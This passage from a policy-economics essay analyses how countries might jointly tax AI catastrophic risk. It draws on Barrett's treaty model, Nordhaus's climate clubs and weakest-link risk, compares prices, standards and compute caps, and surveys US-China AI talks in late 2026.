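The EU and the middle powers have about 43 percent of the market outside China, so the run goes ahead under both rules. The United States and its allies have about 66 percent, which is enough to stop it only under the second rule. Adding India, Brazil and the Gulf states brings them to about 75 percent, which is enough under both. The second rule would be harder to defend in trade law.

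A charge on sales has less influence over Chinese developers. According to Epoch AI, the six leading ones earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Many Chinese developers also give their models away. Losing a foreign market may cost a small developer very little.

### Why countries would rather let others act

A country that taxes AI risk loses business, but people everywhere benefit from the lower risk. A government that counts only the benefits to its own residents will therefore set the tax too low. Economists say a country is free riding when it benefits from other countries' efforts without contributing.

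Suppose the 200 million dollars of expected harm from one training run falls on countries in proportion to their income. If each counted only the harm to its own residents, the United States would tax the run at about 52 million dollars, the EU at 36 million and South Korea at 3 million.

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett asked how many countries would stay in a treaty that nobody can force them to keep. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

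A simple version of his model has ten identical countries. Each country gains 1 unit for every unit of risk that any country removes, and removing q units costs a country q² ÷ 2. Countries outside the treaty count only their own gain, so each removes 1 unit. Treaty members count each other's gains too, so in a treaty with k members, each removes k units.

| Treaty members | Total risk removed | Net gain for a member | Its net gain if it leaves |
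|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 |

In a treaty of ten, a country that leaves saves nearly all its costs and still benefits from what the other nine do. Others would leave for the same reason until only three remained. Many countries stay under some other assumptions about costs and benefits, but Barrett found that this happens mainly when cooperation wouldn't achieve much.

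A treaty with only three members might be a good result for AI if they were the United States, China and the EU, which together have more than 82 percent of the computing power. Three average countries would be a terrible result for a carbon treaty. A treaty between two countries has another advantage. It ends when either one leaves, so neither can quit and still benefit from the other's effort. This works only if each can see whether the other is still charging the tax.

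But real countries differ far more than those in Barrett's model. If countries made cuts in proportion to their computing power, and harm follows income, the United States would make 72 percent of the reduction and get 26 percent of the benefit, while the EU would make less than 5 percent and get 18 percent. European governments therefore have much more to gain from a treaty requiring such cuts than the American government does, and they might have to offer it something in return, such as better trade terms.

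### A club with tariffs

Another solution is to make staying out expensive. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), William Nordhaus proposed that countries with a minimum carbon price put a small tariff on all imports from countries without one. He divided the world into 15 regions and simulated carbon prices from 12.50 to 100 dollars a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 percent.

With no tariff, the club dissolved, which is consistent with Barrett's model. With a carbon price of 12.50 or 25 dollars, fairly low tariffs brought in nearly every region. At 50 dollars, a tariff of 5 percent or more achieved over 90 percent of the possible gains from cooperation. At 100 dollars, even a 10 percent tariff attracted few members.

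Nordhaus found that a border charge on the carbon in imports gave countries much less reason to join than a tariff on all their goods, because most carbon emissions don't come from making traded goods. The difference could be even larger for AI. With the figures from the earlier retaliation example, joining would save a country's developers at most 200 million dollars a year, while a 5 percent tariff on its goods would collect 2 billion.

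The pattern in Nordhaus's results is a problem for a tax on AI risk, because the case for the tax is strongest when the risk is high, and a high risk calls for a high tax, which makes joining expensive. At a rate of 20 percent, a modest tariff might persuade a government to join. If the right rate is 200 percent, as it is with a one in 5,000 chance of disaster, the government might prefer to pay the tariff and keep its AI industry.

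A club also needs large markets inside it. If the United States stayed out, the EU and its partners would have to put tariffs on American goods, and their exporters would suffer if the United States retaliated. Nordhaus thought countries should first change trade law to allow such tariffs and forbid retaliation, which looks very unlikely now. The countries that control chip production could instead refuse to sell chips to countries that don't join, but the United States would have to agree to that too.

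### When the least careful developer sets the risk

The coverage figures are useful only if risk falls in proportion to the activity covered. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer gave an example where it doesn't. An island protected by a ring of dikes floods when water rises above the lowest one, so raising the others doesn't help.

Suppose five developers have models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Each has a 50 percent chance of releasing its model without safeguards if untaxed, and a 5 percent chance if taxed. If each release does separate harm, taxing each additional developer reduces the risk by the same amount. If the first release gives everyone the dangerous ability, the risk depends on the chance of at least one release.

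| Developers covered | Risk left if the harm adds up | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 97% |
| 1 | 82% | 94% |
| 2 | 64% | 89% |
| 3 | 46% | 79% |
| 4 | 28% | 59% |
| 5 | 10% | 23% |

Covering the first of the five developers lowers the chance of a release by about 3 percentage points, and covering the last lowers it by about 37. A coalition that covers four of them achieves only about half of the possible reduction.

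Partial coverage works fairly well against a loss of control during training, as long as each run is unlikely to go wrong and the risks are independent. If five training runs each have a one in 50,000 chance of disaster, the total chance is almost exactly five in 50,000. A tax that removes the danger from four of the runs therefore removes four fifths of the total risk, even though one disaster is enough to cause a catastrophe.

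Protection against misuse depends more on the least careful developer, because attackers can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. If the United States made its developers very careful but one capable open-weight model without safeguards stayed on the internet, attackers would use that one. American precautions would still delay the danger, because the best models would be safe until a less careful developer caught up. The Institute for Progress estimates that this would take about six and a half months.

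This kind of risk also gives a country less reason to free ride once everyone else has joined, because the fifth developer's government can achieve far more by acting than the first one's could. But that government has to care about the danger and be able to afford the precautions. Smallpox was similar, because the virus could spread again from the last country that had it. Richer countries helped pay for vaccination elsewhere, and they might have the same reason to pay for safety work at a careless foreign AI laboratory.

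### A common price or common rules?

Countries that wanted to act together could agree on a minimum price, a set of safety standards or a cap on computation.

A minimum price is probably the easiest of the three to negotiate. The economist Martin Weitzman argued, for carbon, that when governments negotiate a separate limit for each country, every government wants a loose limit for itself and strict ones for others. With a single price, a government can't negotiate a lower rate for itself without lowering everyone else's. Each government keeps the revenue it collects, so the treaty doesn't need to divide any money.

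The minimum rate doesn't have to match the highest rate in the group. In the Home example, if the tax abroad were 10 percent, moving would save only 100 million dollars, no more than the move itself costs.

A cap on computation makes the total more certain, but members have to divide it. The United States would get 72 percent and China 10 percent if shares were in proportion to recent chip purchases, but about 4 percent and 17 percent if they were in proportion to population. It is hard to imagine a formula that both countries would accept.

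A cap would also go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, a cap set 50 percent above current use would have no effect for about four months and then become very strict. Christoph, who favours tradable permits, points out that Europe's carbon market issued too many permits at first and the price crashed.

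Safety standards and prices work best against different kinds of danger. Suppose two developers each create 200 million dollars of expected harm. One can halve its harm for 10 million dollars, and the other can do so for 150 million. Under a tax on assessed risk, halving the harm would cut either developer's tax bill by 100 million dollars, so only the first would do it.

| | Cost of safety work | Harm avoided if it adds up | Harm avoided if attackers use the less safe model |
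|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on assessed risk | $10 million | $100 million | 0 |
| Standard that requires both to halve their harm | $160 million | $200 million | $200 million |

When the harms from the two models add up, the tax has a net benefit of 90 million dollars, compared with 40 million for a standard. When attackers move to the less safe model, the tax achieves nothing, because the second developer pays it instead of making the safety improvement. Governments could raise the second developer's rate until it made the improvement, but they would have to know that attackers would choose its model, so a standard is simpler in that case.

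An agreement could set both a minimum level of safeguards for every frontier model and a minimum price on the remaining risk. Members would still have to watch for governments that offset the price with subsidies or don't enforce the safeguards.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The most important talks are between the United States and China. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), President Trump and President Xi agreed in September 2026 to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a first meeting due by November.

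The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. The two countries had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. But in September Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

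Accounts of the next summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ on how much the leaders agreed. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on minimum guardrails without saying what they are. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent afterwards described a narrower agreement, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The two countries were still arguing about chip exports, and Washington had issued its rule on rented chips three days before the meeting.

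In the United States, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It covers internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. Earlier that month, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to coordinate the speed of AI progress and for governments to cooperate. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed about the pace.

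Proposals for wider coalitions mostly aim to build more AI. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) calls for democracies to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. According to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*, President Macron of France invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power and investment so that they would depend less on the United States and China. These countries could also use the group to charge for access to their customers, but he doesn't appear to have suggested it.

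None of these agreements or proposals includes a price on AI risk. The talks on testing could still help with a future tax, because two governments that trusted the same tests could tax a model at the same rate. The incident channel might eventually provide evidence of how often incidents occur, which a government would need to set that rate.

A tariff club would also have to connect AI policy with trade, and so far the two governments have handled them separately. Their new Board of Trade is working on tariff cuts for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes George Chen, of the consultancy The Asia Group, who thinks both sides may prefer to start with easier subjects such as farm trade.
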